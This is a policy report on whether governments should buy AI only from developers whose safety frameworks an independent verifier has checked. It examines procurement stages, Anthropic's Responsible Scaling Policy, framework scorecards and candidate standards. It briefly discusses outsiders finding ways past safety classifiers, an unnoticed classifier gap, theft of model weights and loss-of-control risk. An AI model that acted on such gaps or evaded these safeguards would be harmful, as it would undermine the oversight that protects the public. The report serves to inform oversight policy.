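# Independent Verification of AI Companies' Safety Frameworks as a Condition of Government Purchasing

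## What is being proposed, and why would a government buyer want it?

AI developers publish policies on the severe risks their models might pose, and for the most part only the developers themselves check whether they follow those policies. Under one proposal for changing this, a government would buy AI systems only from developers whose policies have been checked by a body independent of both the developer and the government.

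A California state department might want an AI assistant to draft letters and summarize case files. Purchases like this are becoming routine, and under the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), state agencies are to help employees get access to vetted generative AI tools. The department might find a product whose developer has published a document on its website promising to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The developer also promises to hold back any model that does too well on these tests until extra safeguards are ready. The purchasing staff can read the document, question the sales team and try out the assistant, but they cannot see the test results, the security around the model, or how the developer decided that a borderline score was acceptable.

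A department that uses an AI assistant to draft letters is no more exposed to a biological attack than anyone else. But the model behind the assistant may well be the same one the developer sells to everyone, and other parts of government use such models for more serious work. In May 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The proposal is therefore partly a way for a buyer to know what it is getting, and partly a way to pursue a public-policy aim through government purchasing.

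A safety framework is a written policy, published on the developer's website, on severe risks from the company's models. It states what the developer tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and the safeguards that follow. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The core is usually a set of if-then commitments. The developer names a capability it considers dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with making a pathogen, and tests for it. If a model reaches the threshold, certain safeguards have to be working before release. These might be filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters which would let a thief run the model.

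A buyer can doubt such a policy for two reasons. The developer may not follow it, which is a problem of adherence. Or the developer may follow it fully and still leave the risk too high because the policy's thresholds or safeguards are poor, which is a problem of adequacy.

### Who checks, and what the certificate means

Developers' own staff run the tests, write up the results and approve the release. They know the model better than any outsider, but they work for a company that stands to lose money if they find a problem.

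An agency can also test the assistant by asking it questions or trying to make it misbehave. The agency would learn something about the product, but very little about whether the developer ran its own tests before or after release, or how easily an intruder could copy the model's weights. A safety framework consists largely of claims about how a company behaves, so verifying it requires someone to examine the company.

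Independent verification gives that job to a body that neither the developer nor the buyer controls. Different writers call this body an auditor, an assessor or an independent verification organization. This report uses "verifier" for all of them.

People use the terms "attestation," "certification" and "accreditation" loosely. An attestation is a supplier's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. A certification is a verifier's formal statement that the supplier meets it. Accreditation is formal recognition that the verifier is competent and independent enough to issue certifications. For the California department, a signed letter from the developer is an attestation. If the department receives a certificate from an audit firm, it should ask who accredited the firm.

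California's executive order uses the word "certifications" for what is actually attestation by companies. Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state departments to recommend "new certifications" for state contracting, in which companies would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents this as a way to vet companies. An opinion piece in Industry Insider, a publication on government technology, endorsed the intent but warned that such a certification is no guarantee on its own.

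### Where a condition could enter the purchase

A government purchase starts with a solicitation, a published document stating what an agency wants and what bidders must submit. The agency could use the solicitation to ask for a verifier's report on the developer's safety framework. The report is a condition if the agency rejects every bid without one, and a preference if it only gives extra points for one. Under a preference, an unverified bidder can still win by offering a lower price.

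Federal buyers already put AI conditions into solicitations, though for purposes quite different from verifying safety frameworks. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal purchasing policy, issued a memorandum on "unbiased" AI, meaning AI that is factually accurate and politically neutral. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), agencies must include compliance requirements in any new solicitation for a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot.

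The agency also has to decide whether a bidder is eligible. It normally looks at the bidder's finances, past performance and integrity. These concern the company more than the product, so a rule about safety frameworks would fit naturally here. In March 2026, for example, President Trump ordered agencies not to do business with contractors that engage in what his order calls racially discriminatory diversity activities. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the federal government, then approved changes to four parts of its purchasing rules, including those on contractor qualifications and standard contract clauses. A president can evidently make company conduct a contracting condition without a new statute. Newsom's order also addresses eligibility. It calls for recommendations on keeping state business away from companies that a court has found to have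 unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

Next, at the award stage, the agency compares the offers, picks a winner and signs the contract. A condition of award is one that the supplier must meet before it can receive the contract. Bidders care whether a rule takes effect at this point or earlier, because a rule that applies at the bidding stage makes the losers pay for verification too. This is less of a concern here than for most products, because one check of a developer's framework could serve every bid that includes its models.

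Clauses in the signed contract bind the supplier for the whole term, but the company selling the assistant is often not the company that trained the model, and a reseller cannot vouch for tests it never saw. The usual remedy is a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must pass on to its own suppliers. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors under GSA's new clause on language models already remain responsible where they do not control the underlying model, and may depend on the model's provider for the information they have to disclose.

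The last stage is performance, when the supplier delivers, the agency pays, and the agency periodically decides whether to extend the contract. A condition can attach to each of these steps. In its memorandum, OMB asks agencies to treat its requirements as material to eligibility and payment, to amend existing contracts where practicable before extending them, and to keep the option of terminating a vendor that refuses to fix a violation. Under the Pentagon's version, contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. For safety frameworks, this stage may matter more than the award, because developers update models during a contract and a certificate issued at signing may describe a model no longer in use.

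The California department might skip most of these steps. Governments often buy through a master contract that another body has already negotiated, and a condition would then have to be in that contract to have any effect. The advantage is that one amendment can bind sellers to many agencies at once. Federal rules can also change quickly. The Department of Commerce (2025) gave its contracting officers revised text for Parts 1 through 53 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal purchasing rulebook. It did so through a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from the standing text for a whole class of contracts. GSA introduced its language-model clause the same way, with formal rulemaking to follow.

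### Why a buyer might want it

The simplest argument is that buyers cannot judge these claims themselves. Observer's *The New Front Line of A.I. Governance Is Procurement* (2026), a commentary on corporate purchasing, argues that most procurement teams lack the expertise to audit AI systems before buying, and that a few dominant vendors can set terms without negotiating. Public buyers seem no better placed. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah for the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026). They classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Much of the AI in these contracts is far from the frontier, so the figures reflect state buyers' general skill rather than how they handle severe risk.

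Expertise alone would not be enough, because much of the evidence is confidential. Full results from testing a model on biological-weapons questions could help someone build a weapon, and a complete description of a company's security would help an attacker. Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. A verifier can read this material under a duty of confidence and publish only its conclusion. Without a verifier, each agency would have to negotiate its own access to the same files, and most would fail.

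The third argument is that government purchasing gives leverage over how companies behave in the commercial market too. Schoemaker's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024) puts federal contract awards at over $760 billion a year and points to cybersecurity, where companies that adopted federal requirements to win contracts often extended them to their commercial business. It describes the cybersecurity framework written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a de facto standard worldwide. Its source is NIST's own summary of comments it had received, which is decent evidence of the framework's reputation but weaker evidence of the effect of purchasing rules. By the paper's figures, AI accounted for $3.3 billion of federal awards in 2022, less than half of one percent of the annual total, though that amount has presumably grown a great deal since. Lawyers writing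 in The Government Contractor (2026) say California's terms for selling AI to the state will likely affect companies' AI policies nationally or globally.

However, large developers also have leverage over the government. According to Observer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 88 percent of enterprise use of language models. A government that refuses to buy from unverified developers may have very few sellers to choose from, and if the large ones decline verification together, it has to relax the requirement or do without their models.

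There is also a political reason. Contract language is easier to change than the law, as Kim and Kesari argue, and a purchasing office may be able to act even when the legislature cannot agree on an AI statute.

### Two documents from 2024

The idea has a history in Washington. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications and information policy, issued eight recommendations on AI accountability. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) treated independent audits as central to any accountability scheme. The agency wanted government to work out guidelines for what an audit covers, and suggested certifying auditors, which this report calls accreditation. It said an audit should at least test the claims made for a system, including claims about processes and controls,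 and should also apply substantive criteria whatever the developer had claimed. Adding the second requirement comes close to distinguishing adherence from adequacy.

NTIA also called for better standard disclosures, work on liability rules, funding for testing staff and infrastructure, and more research. It wanted the federal government to build capacity across sectors, possibly including a national registry of AI audits. It recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk models and systems as needed. It acknowledged that requiring audits of all such models and systems might not yet be feasible because the auditing industry was immature, and that some requirements might have to be delayed. But it also expected requirements to speed the industry's development. This gives some support to a purchasing condition that takes effect after a delay.

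NTIA's recommendation on contracting was milder. It said that suppliers should adopt sound governance and assurance practices for AI used in connection with the contract, and that government should prefer suppliers who offer enough documentation, access and freedom to evaluate. It did not recommend making an independent check a condition of sale, and it covered only the AI used in connection with a contract, which is narrower than a developer's whole policy on severe risk.

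Schoemaker, a US Air Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), came at the problem from the purchasing side two months later. The government's AI risk rules were voluntary at the time or only just entering contracts, and he wanted contract terms to give them force. He made five recommendations:

- Sort AI systems into risk categories and match the required practices to each. OMB's guidance at the time put a sorting arm on an assembly line under the same minimum practices as the seeker on a missile.
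- Let the risk category decide which suppliers need an audit, since audits are costly.
- Train purchasing staff on the standards before enforcement starts.
- Use third-party auditors to make up for scarce government expertise, with a government centre of excellence to oversee them, and leave the final approval to government.
- Use contract rules to make suppliers report AI incidents and to let agencies share the reports.

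Schoemaker came to distrust attestation because of defence contracting, where a 2019 audit found that nine contractors who had vouched for their own cybersecurity had missed many of the required controls. Defence contracting also led him to insist that the government make the decision. When the Pentagon planned to have private assessors certify suppliers under the CMMC scheme, Frank Kendall, later Secretary of the Air Force, objected that judging who may bid for a contract is a job for government. Schoemaker preferred FedRAMP, the federal scheme for cloud services, in which an official decides after a private assessor reports.

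Schoemaker thought third-party auditing would be feasible for AI because the auditor would look at a single product rather than a company's general practices. That reasoning does not carry over to safety frameworks, because checking one means looking at the company's practices. He also blamed part of the trouble in defence on the number of audits, with tens of thousands of suppliers waiting for one. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the proposal would require fewer audits than CMMC did, though each would be deeper.

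Both documents belong to the Biden administration's AI policy, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of it in January 2025.

### Whether any government requires it

As of early December 2026, no government is known to require independent verification of an AI developer's safety framework before buying from that developer. This is most certain for US federal rules and for California, and less certain for the European Union, Britain and Japan.

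Several governments have adopted part of the proposal. GSA's clause on language models took effect on 19 October 2026. The duties listed in MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* cover government data, foreign influence, human oversight and incident notices, but not an outside check of a safety framework. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, does include auditors, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that it is voluntary. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions nothing that would make a federal contract depend on their doing so.

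South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closer in form. Under Article 35, as the law firm Shin & Kim summarizes it, government buyers must give priority to products whose "high-impact" AI has undergone an impact assessment. This is a preference rather than a condition of purchase, and the assessment covers people's fundamental rights, not the developer's policy on severe risks.

California might go further. Newsom asked for certifications covering illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights, but his list was expressly open-ended, and the state has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since 1 January 2026. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts, so those would probably be unaffected for now. The recommendations were due in late July, and it is unclear whether the governor has adopted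 any.

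## How much of a company's safety framework can be checked?

A safety framework contains some promises that an outsider could check in an afternoon and some judgments that experts dispute even when they have all the data. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has plenty of both. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The policy also got the best score in a 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, so the parts a verifier cannot check are unlikely to be much easier to check in the others.

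### The parts, and the evidence for each

The table uses the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, and splits the policy into six parts. The right-hand column lists records a verifier could reasonably ask for.

| Part | What Anthropic promises | Evidence that it kept the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To discuss whether it believes it has crossed any of four thresholds | The written decision, its date and the data behind it |
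| Evaluations | To publish test results for each model that a Risk Report covers | Raw test logs, the exact model version, and any abandoned runs |
| Safeguards | Filters "at least as robust" as its first generation, plus continual attempts to break them | Records of which traffic the filters screened, and results of outside attacks |
| Security of model weights | "A number of noteworthy security controls" | Access logs, a list of who can copy the weights, and break-in tests |
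| Decision rights | Approval of each Risk Report by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Signed approvals and board minutes |
| Reporting | A Risk Report every three to six months, with every redaction disclosed | Publication dates, and the public and full versions side by side |

Decision rights and reporting are the easiest to check because they leave records, such as meeting minutes and dated reports. Minutes can show that the chief executive approved a Risk Report and when, but not how carefully he considered it. Anthropic already plans a similar check. About once a year, it plans to commission a third party to review whether it kept its policy's main procedural commitments, and it says the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If a government required only a check of adherence, Anthropic could probably meet the requirement by submitting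 that review.

Evaluations used to be easier to check than they are now. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of its own lapses under the first version of its safety policy. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair at least for the missed deadline. It then extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

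The delay was trivial, but anyone with the test records could have found it by checking the dates. Anthropic now says that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has a decent reason, since tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or prove too cautious. But a verifier can then confirm only that Anthropic ran the tests it reported, and the policy gives little basis for judging whether they were the right ones.

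A verifier can confirm that a safety filter exists without learning much about whether it works. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content. Anyone who asked during those months whether the classifiers were running would presumably have been told, honestly, that they were. To find the gap, a verifier would probably have needed records of what the classifiers screened, or a tester who happened to send a dangerous request through the affected channel.

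Claims about a safeguard's strength are easier to test when the developer commits to a comparison. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards, through programs called bug bounties. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set the goal of matching or beating all those outsiders, by 1 January 2027, at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. A verifier could redo that comparison from the records, but would still need some judgment, because the test is whether Anthropic's findings are "more substantial in aggregate".

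Controls on model weights resemble those that security auditors check in other industries. Anthropic's plans from 2024 included hardware keys, fake weights as bait for intruders, and a requirement that more than one person authorize access to the weights. But Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, and the phrase "noteworthy security controls" could mean almost anything, so a verifier would need a fuller list.

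Risk Reports can supply part of what a verifier would check. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes sections on monitoring how staff use the company's models, isolating models during training and protecting the weights. A verifier could check each description to see whether the company still does what it described.

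Reading a company's risk report is a much weaker check than testing its claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of its report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who have only the report can find bad arguments but would struggle to find false statements about what the company does.

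### A threshold that experts could not settle

Capability thresholds are the hardest part of a framework to check, and they matter most because they determine when stronger safeguards are required. Several depend on words that are open to interpretation. For example, Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Its threshold for automated research includes a number, but even that did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

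Anthropic counts the research threshold as met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, AI progress is running at double speed, or Anthropic expects it to, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and further acceleration likely. Double speed means one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold, and double speed would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

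In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to a private version and extensive other data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards "not crossed". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind.

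On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In documentation dated 9 November for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

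A verifier would still have to decide whether the policy requires outside review when Anthropic's expected pace of progress meets the threshold but no existing model does. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any Risk Report that is significantly redacted and covers "highly capable" models, and a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. Anthropic lists outside review among its plans for this stage, which suggests that the duty applies, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't.

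In this case, a verifier can establish whether Anthropic reached its decision when it said it did, from the data it cited and by the method in its policy. No verifier could certify that a model is below the threshold as confidently as an accountant can confirm a bank balance. A certificate should therefore separate what the verifier confirmed from what it found reasonable.

### Following a weak framework, or weakening it

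A company can pass a check of adherence to its policy however weak the policy is. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was preparing for more capable models. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, but version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. That may be right, but a verifier checking adherence after the change would have passed the company even if a skilled employee could have stolen the model's weights.

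The larger change came on 24 February 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced that text. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

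Anthropic's own plans differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry at the automated research threshold. Its plans include ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal a model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It thinks this would take security at roughly the fourth level of a scale from the research organization RAND. A developer could carry out everything in Anthropic's plans and still fall well short of the recommendation, and a verifier would be right to report full adherence.

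Anthropic's reason for the change is that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. It also complained that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

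GovAI was cautiously sympathetic. It thought that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments a company would not follow, and it valued the new Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin was harsher. In an exchange reported by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin listed the third version among Anthropic's failings because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with examples of costly restraint, including aggressive filtering of biology requests and a delay to its Mythos model.

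Both sides have a point, but Calvin's matters more for a purchasing rule. If a company commits to stop, a verifier can check whether it went ahead without the safeguards. The remaining commitments to delay depend mostly on rivals. Anthropic commits to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. To check whether Anthropic kept this commitment, a verifier would need to know what it believed about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic itself warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies.

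A company can also do more than its policy requires. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. (Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using new models this way.) Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires neither step, so a verifier checking compliance with it would not give the company credit for them or find a breach if it dropped them.

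Developers can also redefine a threshold as they come close to it. On 8 July, a week before the date when METR thinks a crossing is plausible, Anthropic revised the automated research threshold. The revision made clear that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to define. The METR episode supports the claim that it is hard to define. Whatever the motive for the revision, a verifier checking adherence has to apply the new definition.

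Anthropic put five versions of its safety policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers over the company. Anthropic may publish the new text on the same day it takes effect, but it keeps a public log of changes that buyers can check. A certificate can go out of date when either the policy or the model changes, and one that omits the policy's version number would be close to useless.

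Experts can check adequacy, but their conclusion is an opinion that the company may dispute. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. On the review's summary page, METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. Checking only whether Anthropic had published the report on time would not have prompted such a revision.

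### How twelve frameworks scored on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to grade what companies have promised. In December 2025, the team, from the research group SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process.

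Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve companies would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and best practice was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%, even though companies can copy governance from other industries without waiting for new science. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit, so a verifier at one of those companies might find no earlier checks to build on.

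The findings on wording matter most for verification, because most of the companies qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". The frameworks also often leave unclear who has the final say. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so a verifier judging whether a framework is adequate has no company standard to measure against. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

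The team graded documents rather than conduct, and looked more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality, so a careful company with a thin policy would score badly. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also an author of the study. Other experts might weight the criteria differently, and low scores may also be normal in such a young field. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its framework that it has since replaced, and the third version might score differently.

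### What California's law adds

Until recently, a developer that broke its own framework risked little beyond embarrassment. It now faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, the California law that contains the state's publication requirement. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law also requires the framework to cover models that a developer uses only internally. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that also requires a framework.

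The California law gives verifiers a public text that the developer has a legal duty to follow. A report of non-adherence could therefore be evidence of a violation, which may make developers less willing to open their files. The fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so losing government contracts could easily matter more to a large developer.

The law holds a company to its own wording, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep that wording vague. A developer that promises to test every three months can be fined for testing three days late, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" faces almost no such risk.

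A developer can also address its legal duties in a different document from its better-known policy. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says in a footnote that it uses "separate compliance frameworks" to meet the requirements of laws, such as SB 53, that define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds. Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework the weaker document and says that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a contract rule that refers only to the developer's "published safety framework" would let Anthropic have the weaker one verified. An agency would have to name the document it means, and could reasonably ask for both.

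## Against what standard would a framework be judged?

Once an agency has named the document it wants checked, it still has to give the verifier a standard. This is easy for adherence, because the framework itself is the standard for the company's conduct. To judge adequacy, the verifier needs a standard that the company didn't write. As of early December 2026, no published standard appears both to cover severe risks and to lead to a certificate, so an agency would have to adapt an existing one or write its own.

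### The existing candidates

US agencies would probably turn first to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). Unlike a developer's safety framework, it offers general advice to any organization that builds or uses AI, under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, this means putting someone in charge of AI risk, working out what could go wrong, testing for it and acting on the results. NIST intended the advice to be voluntary and to suit any use of AI. It set no pass mark, so a developer could follow all of the advice and still accept far more risk than a government would.

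NIST came closer to addressing severe risks in July 2024 with a companion document, the Generative AI Profile. It covers twelve risk areas and proposes more than two hundred actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of AI standards and laws. One area is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the actions are suggestions, so a developer could skip the ones on weapons and still truthfully say that it uses the profile.

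One advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that companies can be certified against it. It is an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which a company controls its AI work. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026), a paper on choosing language models for software engineering, uses the standard to judge how mature a model provider's operations are, which seems an appropriate use. But the standard is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. Companies must define and document their checks, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, points out that the standard does not prescribe what those checks should be. A developer could define a weak biological-weapons test, document it, run it on schedule and meet that requirement.

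Two newer schemes, STAR for AI and AIUC-1, add detail to the NIST and ISO documents. AIUC-1 covers the risks of AI agents that businesses deploy, so it would help the California department judge its assistant more than it would help a verifier judge the developer's policy.

The best match is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), because it sets requirements for safety frameworks themselves. Companies that sign must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must then add a safety margin and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company chooses the tiers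 and judges the risk itself, but it must justify both decisions to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.

At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must assess its framework's "adequacy" (whether it suits the risks) and its own "adherence" (whether it has followed the framework), and give reasons for any lapse. These are the two checks a government buyer would want, but under the Code the company carries them out on itself.

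The Code involves outsiders mainly in testing models. Before release, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, secure systems and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. Access can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. After release, the company must also give some evaluators free access, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

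The Code exempts a company from outside testing before release in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also requires outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". An agency that wanted outside testing every time could borrow most of the Code's text, but it would have to delete these exceptions.

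A company does not receive a certificate for signing the Code, and even full adherence does not conclusively show that it has complied with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code. A verifier could use it to help spot what a real framework leaves out.

An agency could also use the 65 criteria from Stelling and colleagues, which go further on adequacy than anything from NIST or ISO. But the highest score in the study was Anthropic's 34%, so any higher pass mark would have excluded every developer.

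### Standards still in draft

In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a US standard for managing severe AI risks. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the project will cover the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyber and biological threats. INCITS, an accredited standards developer, is running the project under the number 594202x. No finished version is known as of early December, and it is unclear whether companies will be able to get certified against the standard.

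Other drafts deal with testing. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardize benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for generative AI, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). In August, NIST published a draft method for organizations that want to build their own evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports. Either could help a verifier judge how a developer tested a model, but someone would still have to decide which results are safe enough.

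CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October it worked with two security agencies on ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. These practices could inform one part of a standard. The White House accord is too short to serve as a standard, since Crowell & Moring describes it as a single page.

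| Standard | Process or outcome? | Severe risks? | Certificate? | What a verifier could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | Process | Some, as suggestions | No | The developer organizes its risk work along recognized lines |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | Only if the company includes them | Yes | The developer runs a documented management system |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Mostly process, with some outcomes | Yes, four by name | No | The developer took the required steps and justified the risk it accepted |
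| INCITS 594202x | Not yet clear | Yes | Not yet clear | Nothing until INCITS finishes it |

### Rules, goals and safety cases

Whoever writes the standard has to decide how much to dictate. Prescriptive rules require specific measures, such as encrypting stored model weights with at least 256-bit security. A verifier can check these quickly, but a company can follow every rule and still have a vulnerability that the rule-writer didn't anticipate. The standard can instead set an outcome goal, such as preventing criminals from stealing the weights, and let the company choose the method. This copes better with new technology but is much harder to verify, because a year without a theft may only mean that no competent attacker tried.

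The Code's security appendix mixes the two, pairing each objective with specific measures. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reader can examine. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer might argue that its filters stop dangerous requests, citing the results of attacks on the filters, and that its staff would notice if the filters stopped working, citing monitoring records. A verifier would ask whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims together are enough. A lapse like Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap would badly damage the claim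 about monitoring.

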